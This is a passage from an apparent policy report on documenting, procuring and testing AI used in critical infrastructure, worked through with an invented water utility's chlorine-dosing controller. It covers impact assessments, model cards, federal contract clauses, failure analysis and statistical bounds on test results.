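The forum posts are weaker evidence. Only about 5 per cent of them fell into the three groups that the researchers tied specifically to these visas, people with bad experiences probably post more, and no applicant can tell whether the sorting tool caused a delay. But applicants did describe a harm that the department's answers barely mention, which was waiting for months while a job offer ran out or a due date approached. A tool that never refuses anyone can still affect people by changing how long they wait. The water utility would make an equivalent mistake if it rated the impact as small because the AI can't shut off the supply, and ignored that the AI could leave water slightly under-treated for weeks.

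*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), an earlier critique, examined the assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment opens with yes-or-no questions, including whether the stakes of the decision are very high, and leaves no room to elaborate. Its mitigation questions cover whether the department has a documented process for unexpected impacts, but not which design choices might cause them. A "yes" to either question would give an engineer responsible for chlorine almost no information to act on.

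The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool shows how little the mitigation score can matter. The tool finds claims that a recalculation would not change, so staff can work on active claims first. Its raw impact score was 30. Its mitigation score was 29, far below the threshold for a deduction, so its current score was also 30. That put it at Level I, with no expert review and no public notice. This may be reasonable for a modest tool when officers still recalculate a claim if a client inquires. But a department at Level I gains nothing in the scoring by improving weak safeguards, and the deduction is all-or-nothing at every level.

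### Form-filling and responsibility

The World Privacy Forum pointed out in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that Canada's process depends on departments assessing themselves. It found the same of tools from Dubai and a university in Ghana. The team that wants to launch a system also chooses the answers that determine how much scrutiny the system gets. A team with 61 mitigation points needs only one more to cut its impact score by 15 per cent, which can remove a whole level of safeguards if the score is near a boundary. The Secretariat can ask for evidence, but a team under pressure may reasonably bet that it won't.

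Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that even a badly completed form records a date and the name of someone responsible. The Canadian form names the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. After publication, that official can't easily claim that nobody had considered a risk, and anyone can compare the answers with what happens later. In the visa assessment, the department states that officers make every refusal. If someone traced even one refusal to the software, the statement would be false and the public would know who was responsible for it.

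This reply seems right about specific statements but wrong about ratings, because no event could prove that "moderate impact" was false. So the utility should copy Canada's timing, its duty to publish and its named official, and use the seven American elements as the document's outline. It should leave out the total score, or at least never use it to excuse the system from a safeguard. Where the Canadian form has a tick, the utility should give a figure and show where it came from, such as "In 17 of 20 night-time drills, operators noticed the wrong dose within 30 minutes." Because that result would be embarrassing to publish, the utility would probably fix its alarms first.

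Who signs the assessment also matters. Under the 2023 Canadian table, a system at Level I or II needs no approval to operate, although the 2024 proposals would require a senior official to approve every assessment. The utility's project manager understands the dosing system best, but has spent a year promising that it will work. The general manager should sign, because they can still refuse to switch the system on.

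## Describing the system and getting the facts from the vendor

The assessment has to describe the dosing software before the general manager can sign it, and the vendor has many of the facts needed. The vendor will probably offer a model card, which is a good start but describes the product in general, and residents need to know what the software will do at their waterworks.

### Model cards and system cards

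In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document with nine parts: the model's details (such as its maker and version), its intended use, factors that might affect how well it works, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

The main proposal in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that developers should break results down by factor instead of reporting one average. In the paper's example, software that detects smiles wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups. Factors can also include the type of camera or the lighting. At a water plant, the equivalents would be the make of the chlorine sensor and the temperature of the water.

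Suppose the vendor's card gives an average dosing error of 0.03 milligrams per litre across 40 plants. That average could come from 38 plants with an error of 0.02 and two with an error of 0.22 that draw on a river prone to flooding. A utility on a similar river would need to see the results for those two plants, not just the average.

Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now publish system cards, which cover the model together with the filters and instructions around it. Some run to more than a hundred pages. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memo M-26-04, notes that cards often summarise how the developer trained the model, which risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests. It also notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card, for the model, the system and the data.

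### Why a card does not describe a controller

A developer writes the model card for a general model before knowing where anyone will install it. Suppose the vendor built its dosing model at plants where water spends half an hour in the tank, but at the invented utility it spends five hours. The outlet reads 0.9 milligrams per litre, and the AI raises the dose from 0.9 to 1.0. After an hour, the outlet would reach 1.0 − 0.1e^(−2), or about 0.99, in the small tank, but only 1.0 − 0.1e^(−1/5), or about 0.92, in the utility's tank. An AI used to the small tank might conclude that the first increase was too small and keep adding chlorine until the water was well over the target. The model card could be entirely accurate without including this risk.

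The gap is wider when a vendor builds on another company's language model, for example to sell the utility an assistant that explains alarms to operators. The developer's system card would cover the underlying model but could not cover the instructions the vendor wrote for the assistant, the plant manuals it searches, or whether it is connected to the pump controller.

### The fields an operational system needs

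The utility can close most of this gap by adding seven fields to the card. The table gives possible entries for the dosing system, assuming the utility decides to let the AI act alone within a narrow range.

| Field | What the utility would publish |
|---|---|
| Place in the control loop | The AI reads the instruments and sends a dose to the pump controller every five minutes. The pump controller, which contains no AI, sets the pump speed. |
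| Degree of authority | The AI acts alone between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. An operator must approve any dose outside that range. The pump controller enforces the range, and a separate device refuses any dose below 0.6. |
| Inputs, and what happens when they fail | The AI uses flow, temperature and cloudiness at the inlet, and chlorine at the outlet. If a signal disappears for two minutes, the AI holds the last dose and sounds an alarm. It cannot detect a sensor that drifts slowly, so operators check the chlorine sensor against a laboratory sample every shift. |
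| Operating limits | Flow must be between 600 and 1,400 cubic metres an hour, and the water between 4 and 22 °C. The vendor has no data on floodwater, so operators switch the AI off during flood warnings. |
| Software version | The control software, the trained model and the site settings each have a version label. The published combination is the one that the utility tested. |
| Supplier chain | The vendor sells and maintains the system. A second company trained the model, and a third makes the chlorine sensor. |
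| Who may change it | The utility's control engineer may change the site settings. The vendor may install new software only with the general manager's written consent. The model does not learn during use. |

The entry on authority should name what enforces the range. It is much better for the pump controller to enforce it than the AI's own software, because a faulty update to that software could remove the limit. The vendor's updates do not change the controller.

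The entry on inputs is probably the hardest to get right. Software can easily detect a missing signal, but a sensor stuck at a plausible value appears to be working normally. Vendors tend to describe how their products handle missing signals. The utility should ask how they handle stuck sensors, and publish the answer even if it is that the AI would not detect the fault.

Operating limits affect how much time people have to respond. At 600 cubic metres an hour, water spends more than eight hours in the tank on average, but at 1,400 it spends about three and a half. An alarm that gives operators enough warning on a quiet night may be too slow on a hot afternoon when many people are watering their gardens.

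The control software, the model and the settings each need their own version label because they can change independently, and a change to any of them can make the old test results irrelevant. An exact version number might help an intruder look up known weaknesses, so the utility could publish a plain label such as "release B" and keep the real number in the restricted annex. Readers could still check that the release in use is the one the utility tested.

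The utility knows where it will connect the AI and which of its staff may change the settings, but only the vendor can say what conditions the training data covered, which companies supplied the parts, or how the software is meant to respond to a missing reading.

### How completely developers fill in their documents

Evidence on general AI models suggests that the utility can't rely on vendors to volunteer such facts. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Developers completed the section on training most consistently. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and a water utility needs the last two most. Many of those developers were giving their models away, though, so the findings may be weak evidence about companies that sell AI.

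The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more relevant to commercial vendors. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new indicators and companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

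None of those companies is known for making chlorine controllers, and a disclosed figure can be wrong. But the spread from 14 to 95 suggests that disclosure depends more on a company's choices than on any technical barrier. A buyer can influence those choices, mainly before it signs the contract.

### What US purchasing rules obtain

Most agencies buy their AI rather than build it, so the contract largely determines what they know and what they can publish. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22, contains the main federal rules. An agency must make an initial judgement about whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact AI, and must say so in the solicitation when practicable. Agencies usually advertise solicitations openly, so this may be the first public sign that an agency plans to use AI in a critical role.

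A footnote here describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas M-25-21 uses the broader phrase "a principal basis". The footnote refers readers to M-25-21 for the meaning, so the broader wording should prevail, but a purchasing officer who reads only one of the memos could get this wrong.

For high-impact uses, agencies must tell vendors what documentation to supply. OMB says, for example, that agencies should require enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment, but it doesn't list particular documents. The testing requirements in OMB's memo are firmer. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

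Under the memo, contracts must not prohibit agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its system or what the results were. A contract could meet this requirement and still forbid the agency to show the results to anyone outside. The memo neither guarantees nor forbids publication, so an agency that wants to publish has to negotiate for the right to do so.

Memo M-26-04 is more specific about documents, but it is mainly about large language models. Agencies buying one must request four things:

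- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report bad outputs

The memo has no term on publishing these, but many developers already post them on their own websites, so publication is rarely a problem. The more useful items are optional. An agency that decides it needs more may ask for evaluation results, or for the changes a vendor has made to someone else's model, which the developer's system card doesn't cover.

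However, OMB wrote the memo to enforce two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and the memo tells agencies to focus any extra requests on those principles. A vendor could answer every question without mentioning a failed sensor. Agencies may apply the memo to other kinds of AI, including a dosing model, but it would not suit them well. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

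### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts other federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all AI capabilities, so it would have covered a dosing controller in a federal plant. Its list of documents is the most useful in any of the federal texts. On request, contractors would have had to supply existing documents on how the system makes decisions, its known limitations and its performance, along with anything else an agency needed for its impact assessment.

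The next paragraph of the draft would have kept much of it from the public. The government could not disclose a contractor's confidential documentation "absent specific legal requirements", so an agency could have published it only if the law required it to, not merely because it wanted to be open. This is a good argument for making pre-deployment disclosure a legal duty, because a clause like this one would override a voluntary policy.

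In June, GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft also stated that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets.

The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and requires contractors to provide documentation where compliance depends on how an agency configures the model. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. None of the changes Will describes gives agencies a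 right to publish what they receive.

The final clause would not apply to a dosing model trained on flow and temperature readings, because that is not a language model. GSA addressed many of the industry's complaints by narrowing the clause, but this excluded most operational technology from the only clause that might have covered it.

### European and local templates

A city utility could borrow from the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act closely. It requires the supplier to hand over technical documentation and instructions for use, and it requires the system to keep logs. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a main contract that covers matters such as intellectual property and liability. The utility would therefore have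 to check that no confidentiality term in the main contract stops it from publishing the information it obtains under the clauses.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments that the city of San José started in 2023, offers a simpler option. Vendors use its AI FactSheet to describe a system's training data, performance, bias and robustness, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. Those conditions are the closest the form comes to the operating limits that a plant needs. Judging by its main headings, the form has no fields for the control loop or the degree of authority, so the utility should add the seven fields above. The fact sheet isn't binding by itself, so the utility would also have to require bidders to complete it and say in the tender that it will publish the answers.

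### The rights to put in the contract

The utility first needs the right to obtain documents from the vendor. The vendor should complete its part of the seven fields, supply the model card and test reports, and update them with every release. OMB says agencies should identify its documentation requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The utility could likewise withhold the last instalment until the documents arrive.

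Test access should cover the exact version the plant will run, installed with the plant's own settings. OMB requires agencies' independent evaluations to use data the agencies have defined themselves, and says the vendor should not have access to it. Otherwise the vendor could tune the model to the test. For the utility, the hidden data might be a year of its own readings, including the week the river flooded. The contract should also let the utility bring in outside testers.

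Federal terms are weakest on notice of changes. Under M-25-22, agencies need only consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. According to Will, GSA's final clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or degrades performance. This seems to allow them to report the change after making it, and the invented utility sends 168,000 cubic metres of water to the city in seven days.

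GSA's March draft had a better term, which would have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to let the government run a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. The utility should go further and forbid any change until it has run the new version in shadow mode for a month and consented in writing. The same term should cover AI features added by updates to equipment the utility already owns, since it might otherwise acquire an AI controller without deciding to buy one.

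The March draft gave contractors 72 hours to report confirmed or suspected security incidents. Incident reports need a wider definition, since that one may not cover a model that sets a bad dose because its training data included no floodwater. The utility should ask the vendor to report any dangerous output, at any of the vendor's customers, within 24 hours, with names removed if necessary. A small plant may run for years without a serious fault, so its operators will learn about rare faults mostly from other plants.

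Last, the contract should state that the utility may publish the completed fields, the test results and the incident reports, and that this permission overrides the vendor's standard terms. GSA's final clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting commercial terms, including those that users accept by clicking a button.

Who owns the logs also affects what can be published. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to let contractors keep security logs, usage metrics and other system data that contain no government data. That may be reasonable for office software, but if the vendor owned the record of how often operators overruled the AI, the utility might need the vendor's permission to publish facts about its own control room.

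A small utility may not have the bargaining power to obtain all five rights. It could buy jointly with its neighbours, or copy terms that a larger city has already won. If it can get only some of the rights, it should insist on permission to publish and control over changes. Engineers can partly reconstruct missing documentation by testing the system, but a confidentiality clause could still stop the utility from publishing what they find.

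### Trade secrets and facts the vendor does not have

Vendors object that publication would give away trade secrets, roughly facts that have commercial value because competitors don't know them. Some of their concern is justified. A rival could save a lot of work by learning how the vendor cleaned its training data or which combinations of readings predict chlorine demand. If vendors expected to lose such secrets, the better ones might not bid.

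But the seven fields require almost none of this. An engineer can find out how a controller handles a failed sensor by disconnecting the sensor, without seeing any code. OMB similarly tells agencies to request cards and user guides but to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell its products.

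Test results are a harder case, because a vendor can truthfully say that publishing a poor error rate would help its competitors. But it would help them by informing buyers, and a public body has no good reason to keep other public bodies from knowing how safe a product is. Error rates for a system that treats drinking water should be public even if the vendor would prefer otherwise.

A vendor can also stamp "confidential" on every page. The contract should require it to mark only specific passages, explain the harm that publishing each one would cause, and write a version that the utility can publish. The vendor's marking does not determine whether a passage qualifies for a legal exemption.

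The more serious objection is that the vendor often doesn't have the facts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that most contractors integrate or use other companies' language models and cannot make those companies disclose anything. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. BSA, a software industry group, argued that most service providers probably couldn't comply with the June draft. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer may not know that the vendor exists. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said the obligations that the draft would have passed down to such developers were unworkable.

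The risk to people who drink the water is the same whether the vendor is hiding a fact or never knew it. It seems unfair to punish a small integrator when another company didn't provide the information, so the utility could excuse the vendor from liability and still publish the statement "The vendor could not establish whether the training data included water below 4 °C." The utility should then keep the AI in an advisory role in cold weather until someone has tested it, or buy a controller from a company that knows the answer.

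## Testing how the system fails and reporting it

The contract gives the utility the right to test the exact version of the software it will run. But testers mostly find the failures they look for, so the engineers should work out what could go wrong, and how, before choosing tests.

### From hazards to failure modes

A hazard is a condition of the plant that could harm people. The dosing system has at least three: the water leaves the tank with less than 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, it leaves with too much (more than 1.5, say), or it stops flowing. A software fault that froze the controls could cause the third by forcing operators to close the inlet, which is easy to overlook in a project about dosing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in infrastructure, contrasts a failed model at a bank, which might cause a needless fraud alert,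 with a failed AI control system at a water utility, which might leave the pipes dry.

Engineers then trace each hazard to the failure modes that could cause it. The older of the two main methods is failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set down as a procedure in 1949. It starts from the parts. For each one, engineers list the ways it can fail, with the cause, the effect and how anyone would notice. A few lines for the dosing system might look like this:

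| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the water | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet sensor reads too high | Fouling or slow drift | The AI cuts the dose | Add a false offset to the signal |
| Flow signal sticks at a normal value | Failed transmitter | The pump adds too little chlorine when the flow rises | Freeze the signal during a simulated morning peak |
| New dose reaches the pump late | Overloaded network | The dose suits conditions that have passed | Delay the messages by one to ten minutes |
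| AI misjudges unfamiliar water | No floodwater in the training data | The dose is too low for water that uses up chlorine | Replay flood weeks that the vendor has never seen |

Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three numbers. The product has the same weakness as the Canadian impact score. A fault that could make thousands of people ill, but is very unlikely and fairly easy to notice, might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a nuisance alarm might score 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 and rank above it. The utility should publish the severity scores separately.

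Checking parts one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations of problems. Suppose the outlet sensor reads chlorine 0.6 milligrams per litre too high. The AI cuts the dose to 0.8, the lowest it may set on its own, and in clean water the outlet settles at a safe 0.8. If instead the sensor works but organic matter from the river uses up 0.4, the AI raises the dose to its ceiling of 1.2, and the outlet again settles at 0.8. If both problems occur at once, a dose of 0.8 leaves only 0.4 at the outlet, which is below the minimum, while the faulty sensor shows the target of 1.0.

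System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better at finding problems like this. Engineers start from the hazards and draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the plant: here the AI, the pump controller, the operators and the vendor, who supplies updates. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. Then they look for reasons a controller might do any of these, including a wrong picture of the plant. A typical finding is an AI that learned at plants with small tanks and so keeps adding chlorine at this one. An engineer checking each part for faults could easily miss this, because no part has broken.

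The second method also suits language-model agents, which act through other software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 review, finds systemic failure modes that appear when engineers connect a model's reasoning and tools to critical grid functions.

A small utility could do rough versions of both analyses with its own operators, who know the equipment's faults. Neither analysis gives the probability of a failure or proves that the list of possible failures is complete. These limits are a good reason to publish the list, including the failures that nobody has found a way to test.

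### What each kind of test can find

CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations let engineers try many versions quickly. Operators should then test it on more realistic systems outside production, including setups that connect real controllers to a simulated plant (hardware in the loop). The AI should go into production for further testing only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies don't define "sufficient", so operators have to decide for themselves, which requires knowing what each test can miss.

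Historical replay is the quickest test. The engineers feed the AI old readings and record the dose it would have set, so they can get through 2,000 days, about five and a half years, in an afternoon. But the old outlet readings reflect the doses that operators chose. If an operator set 1.0 and the AI would have set 0.8, the archive doesn't contain the outlet reading that 0.8 would have produced. The engineers have to calculate it from a model of the tank, and the result is only as accurate as that model. Replay also overstates the AI's performance if the vendor trained it on the same days.

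In a simulation, the AI's dose changes the simulated water, which changes the next reading, so engineers can see mistakes build up. They can also try things that would be too risky in a real plant. But a simulation can't show the effects of anything its builders left out, and its errors can grow over time. The chlorine experiment described below used a neural network to imitate a slower standard simulator. The error score of the network's simplest version rose from 42 on 25-minute forecasts to 254 on 250-minute forecasts. A version trained to forecast further ahead rose only from 33 to 43. Water spends five hours in the utility's tank, so the utility should ask how accurate any simulator is over at least that long.

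Shadow mode uses the real sensors, the real network and current river conditions, so it is the best way to find delays, mislabelled signals and other installation faults. Like replay, it can't show how the AI's dose would affect the water, because the operators' dose is still the one used. It also can't show how operators behave once they start to rely on the AI. It covers only the weather that occurs during the trial, so a trial from May to July won't test the AI on freezing water.

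To test how the system handles degraded inputs, testers can deliberately make a signal disappear, stick, drift, jump about or arrive late. Four inputs and five faults give 20 single faults and 150 pairs of faults on different inputs, few enough for the utility to simulate every one. It would then have to repeat the tests in several kinds of water, since the dangerous combination above involved only one broken sensor. These tests show how the system responds to a fault, but the utility has to use maintenance records to find out how often that fault occurs.

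Tests of unusual conditions should extend up to and beyond the utility's published operating limits. At 3 °C or 1,500 cubic metres an hour, the AI may still set a good dose, but it matters more whether it detects that conditions are outside the checked range and alerts an operator.

A thousand ordinary days without trouble provide almost no evidence about how a system will withstand an attack, because an attacker looks for the worst case instead of waiting for it to come up by chance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, attackers can corrupt the training data or craft inputs that mislead a finished model. The utility can publish which broad classes of attack its testers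 covered, who did the testing and whether any serious finding remains open. Details that would help someone carry out an attack should go in the restricted annex.

### The federal testing duty and the guidance around it

OMB memo M-25-21 makes pre-deployment testing the first of its minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must "develop pre-deployment testing", prepare plans to reduce the risks and identify the benefits they expect. The testing and plans must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", which should rule out relying on a vendor's demonstration. But the memo does not specify a number of trials, the conditions to test or a pass mark, so an agency could argue that it had complied after a few tests in easy conditions. The memo also does not require agencies to publish the results.

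OMB's memo also covers vendors who won't let agencies inspect their product. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data must test the AI in other ways, such as querying it and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

Querying works well for a controller. The utility can enter any combination of flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine and record the dose the AI sets. It won't learn why the AI set that dose, and it could miss a rare combination that triggers a bad dose, but the same is true of most testing.

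Sending the data to the vendor is much weaker, because the vendor runs the test and sees the questions, which OMB's purchasing memo tries to prevent. If the utility has no alternative, it should not reuse any batch of data the vendor has seen, and it should keep the data from the flood weeks for a test it runs itself.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement, like the other minimum practices, if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, where law and policy allow, so the public may learn more about a test the agency skipped than about one it ran.

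NIST is preparing more specific guidance. In April 2026 it announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which would adapt its general framework for managing AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note for the profile, lists the demands the profile should address: rigorous testing, predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", which means getting worse gradually and visibly instead of all at once. One example is a plant-monitoring system that its operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity", which is a helpful way to think about the dosing AI's operating limits. The note is a plan, though, and contains no pass-or-fail criteria for engineers to test against. On its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* page, NIST invites operators to help write the profile,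 and a water utility with test results would be a useful contributor.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, is closer to a working method. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation decides what it wants to know about the AI, then puts it through a set of "events" that produce the relevant data. The four-stage method is meant to fit any kind of AI, so the utility would still have to choose its own conditions and limits.

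A third draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests of language models. According to the news site Executive Gov, it advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered. That advice also applies to a dosing model, even though it isn't a language model. Officials looking for these documents may see "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", because NIST has begun to change the term following an executive order of 29 September 2026.

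None of this is a safety standard for AI in a plant. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. They also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. These thresholds belong in the fallback plan.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the utility replays 2,000 days, and on every one of them the AI keeps the calculated outlet level within its limits. Let *p* be the true chance of a bad day. If the days are independent, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

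(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 2,000 days, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015. After five and a half years with a perfect record, the utility can therefore claim only that the AI has a bad day at most once in about 667 days. At that rate, it could still send badly treated water to 160,000 people about every 22 months.

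Many residents would want something closer to one bad day in ten years. Ten years is 3,650 days, so the utility would need 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 clean days, or thirty years. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. With one bad day in 2,000, the upper bound rises to one in about 420, and supporting a claim of one in ten years would take more than 17,000 days.

The same arithmetic applies to shadow mode. Running it for a month before each software update is useful, but a system that fails on almost one day in ten could still go 30 days without a failure. The utility should therefore also replay the whole archive on the new version. It can't count the old version's days without a failure towards the new version's total, because the update may have introduced a new fault.

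#### Why 2,000 days are fewer than they look

The formula assumes that each day is an independent trial, but river conditions usually change little from one day to the next. Suppose that they change only once a week, so that the AI does well or badly for seven days at a time. Then 2,000 days contain only about 286 independent trials, and the bound on bad weeks is 3/286, or one in 95. That is still at most one bad episode every 667 days, but each episode now lasts a week, so the share of days with bad water could be seven times as high as the simple calculation implies.

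Rare conditions reduce the number much further. If the main danger is the spring flood, the archive contains only five or six floods, however many days it covers. After five floods without a failure, the equation above gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the failure rate per flood, because an AI that failed that often would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing the utility's record.

The vendor's 40 plants could together accumulate 10,950 clean days in about nine months. But their tanks and rivers differ from the utility's, and if they all use the same model, they share its mistakes. A simulator could produce 10,950 days overnight, but the bound would then apply to failures inside the simulator and would not account for the chance that the simulator is wrong.

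In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could run tests long enough to confirm the failure rates that aviation demands. A common target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the statistical rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because the reliability calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible test could establish that.

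Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if testers have no strong prior reason to trust a program, a run without failures supports only about even odds of another equally long. After the utility's 2,000 days, the AI would therefore have about an even chance of getting through the next five and a half years without a bad day.

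Waterworks need a much less strict standard than one failure in a billion hours, so testing can support a useful part of the claim. Simpler equipment has to support the rest. The device that refuses any dose below 0.6 contains no learned model, and an engineer can check every response it can give. But it would have accepted the dose of 0.8 that left too little chlorine in the example with organic matter, so the utility has to show that the safeguard covers the specific failures on its list.

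### Experiments on water networks and power grids

The closest published experiment to the utility's plan is *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026), which trained AI controllers to add chlorine at five points in a simulated pipe network. The controllers received readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters every five minutes. The scenarios came from a chlorination contest at IJCAI, a large AI conference (*Competitions and Challenges*, 2025). The simulator added germs or organic matter to the water at times and places the controllers couldn't see.

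The researchers judged each controller on five measures: breaches of the chlorine limits, evenness across the network, smoothness of dosing, chlorine used, and infection risk. Because contamination was random, they left infection risk out of training and measured it only at the end. The table gives three of the measures for the final test. Lower is better in every column.

| Controller | Limit breaches | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
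|---|---|---|---|
| Constant low dose | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant high dose | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| AI trained by trial and reward | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| AI evolved on one combined score | 0.113 | 3,456 | 5.160 |
| AI evolved on four goals, added in stages | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

Two of the AI controllers had collapsed during training and were adding almost no chlorine. They still had about the fewest limit breaches, probably because the incoming water already contained some chlorine. The researchers preferred the controller in the last row, which would also be the better choice for people drinking the water, but the controller trained by trial and reward beat it on all four measures used in training. A utility that tested only for chlorine limits and cost would have picked software that did almost nothing. The utility's list of hazards should therefore include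 illness as well as chlorine levels, and at least one test should measure illness directly.

The favourable result for the staged controller is weak evidence about real plants because it comes from one network and one three-day scenario. If the utility treated that scenario as a single pass-or-fail trial, a pass would give an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate, which is too high to be useful. Monsia and colleagues want simulations lasting months or years, and a wider variety of networks.

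Research on electricity grids has focused on language models that operate engineering software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) includes a trial of GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair a grid after a fault by adjusting generators, switching lines or cutting demand. It then recalculates the power flows to check whether the repair worked. In one run, it disconnected a line, found excessive voltage at two points, turned down the generators and confirmed that no violations remained.

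The trial used three small standard test networks with 13 scenarios each, 39 in all. On each network, four scenarios had no stable solution at the start, three had voltage problems, three had overloaded lines, two involved the loss of equipment, and one was a normal grid with nothing to fix. The utility should copy the normal case, because it can show whether an AI makes unnecessary changes to a working system. The scoring also sensibly separates runs that removed every violation from runs that only reduced the number.

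But 39 scenarios are too few to support a strong claim. Even if the system passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 per cent, and 39 per cent for the six scenarios involving lost equipment. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what happens on a grid, but the researchers chose them in advance.

Other grid projects have useful ideas for test design. *GridMind* (2025) describes an agent that simulates the loss of each transmission element in turn. The utility could test its 20 single sensor faults the same way. Before the language model interprets a result, GridMind's software checks that the calculation reached a solution and that power in and power out balance. *Grid-Agent* (2025) adds trial runs in an isolated copy of the grid and automatically reverses changes that don't work. The paper concludes that these protections make the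 system suitable for critical infrastructure, but results on standard test networks aren't enough to establish that.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents to help transmission operators with grid studies. It acknowledges that the experiments to validate its measures have not yet been done, and calls for practitioners to help assess how well an agent recovers from errors. An agency considering a similar tool could reasonably wait for those results or run the experiments itself in shadow mode.

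### A format for the results

The utility should publish its test plan before it starts testing. The plan should define failure (for instance, an outlet level below 0.5 for more than 15 minutes) and state the number of trials and the result that would stop the project. Otherwise a team could run five trials, publish the one without a failure and describe the other four as practice.

The results can then fit in one table, with invented figures here:

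| Test of release B | Conditions covered | Failures / trials | 95% upper bound | Conditions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | All seasons, five floods | 0 / 2,000 days | One day in 667, if days are independent; 45% of floods | Effects of the AI's own doses, except as calculated |
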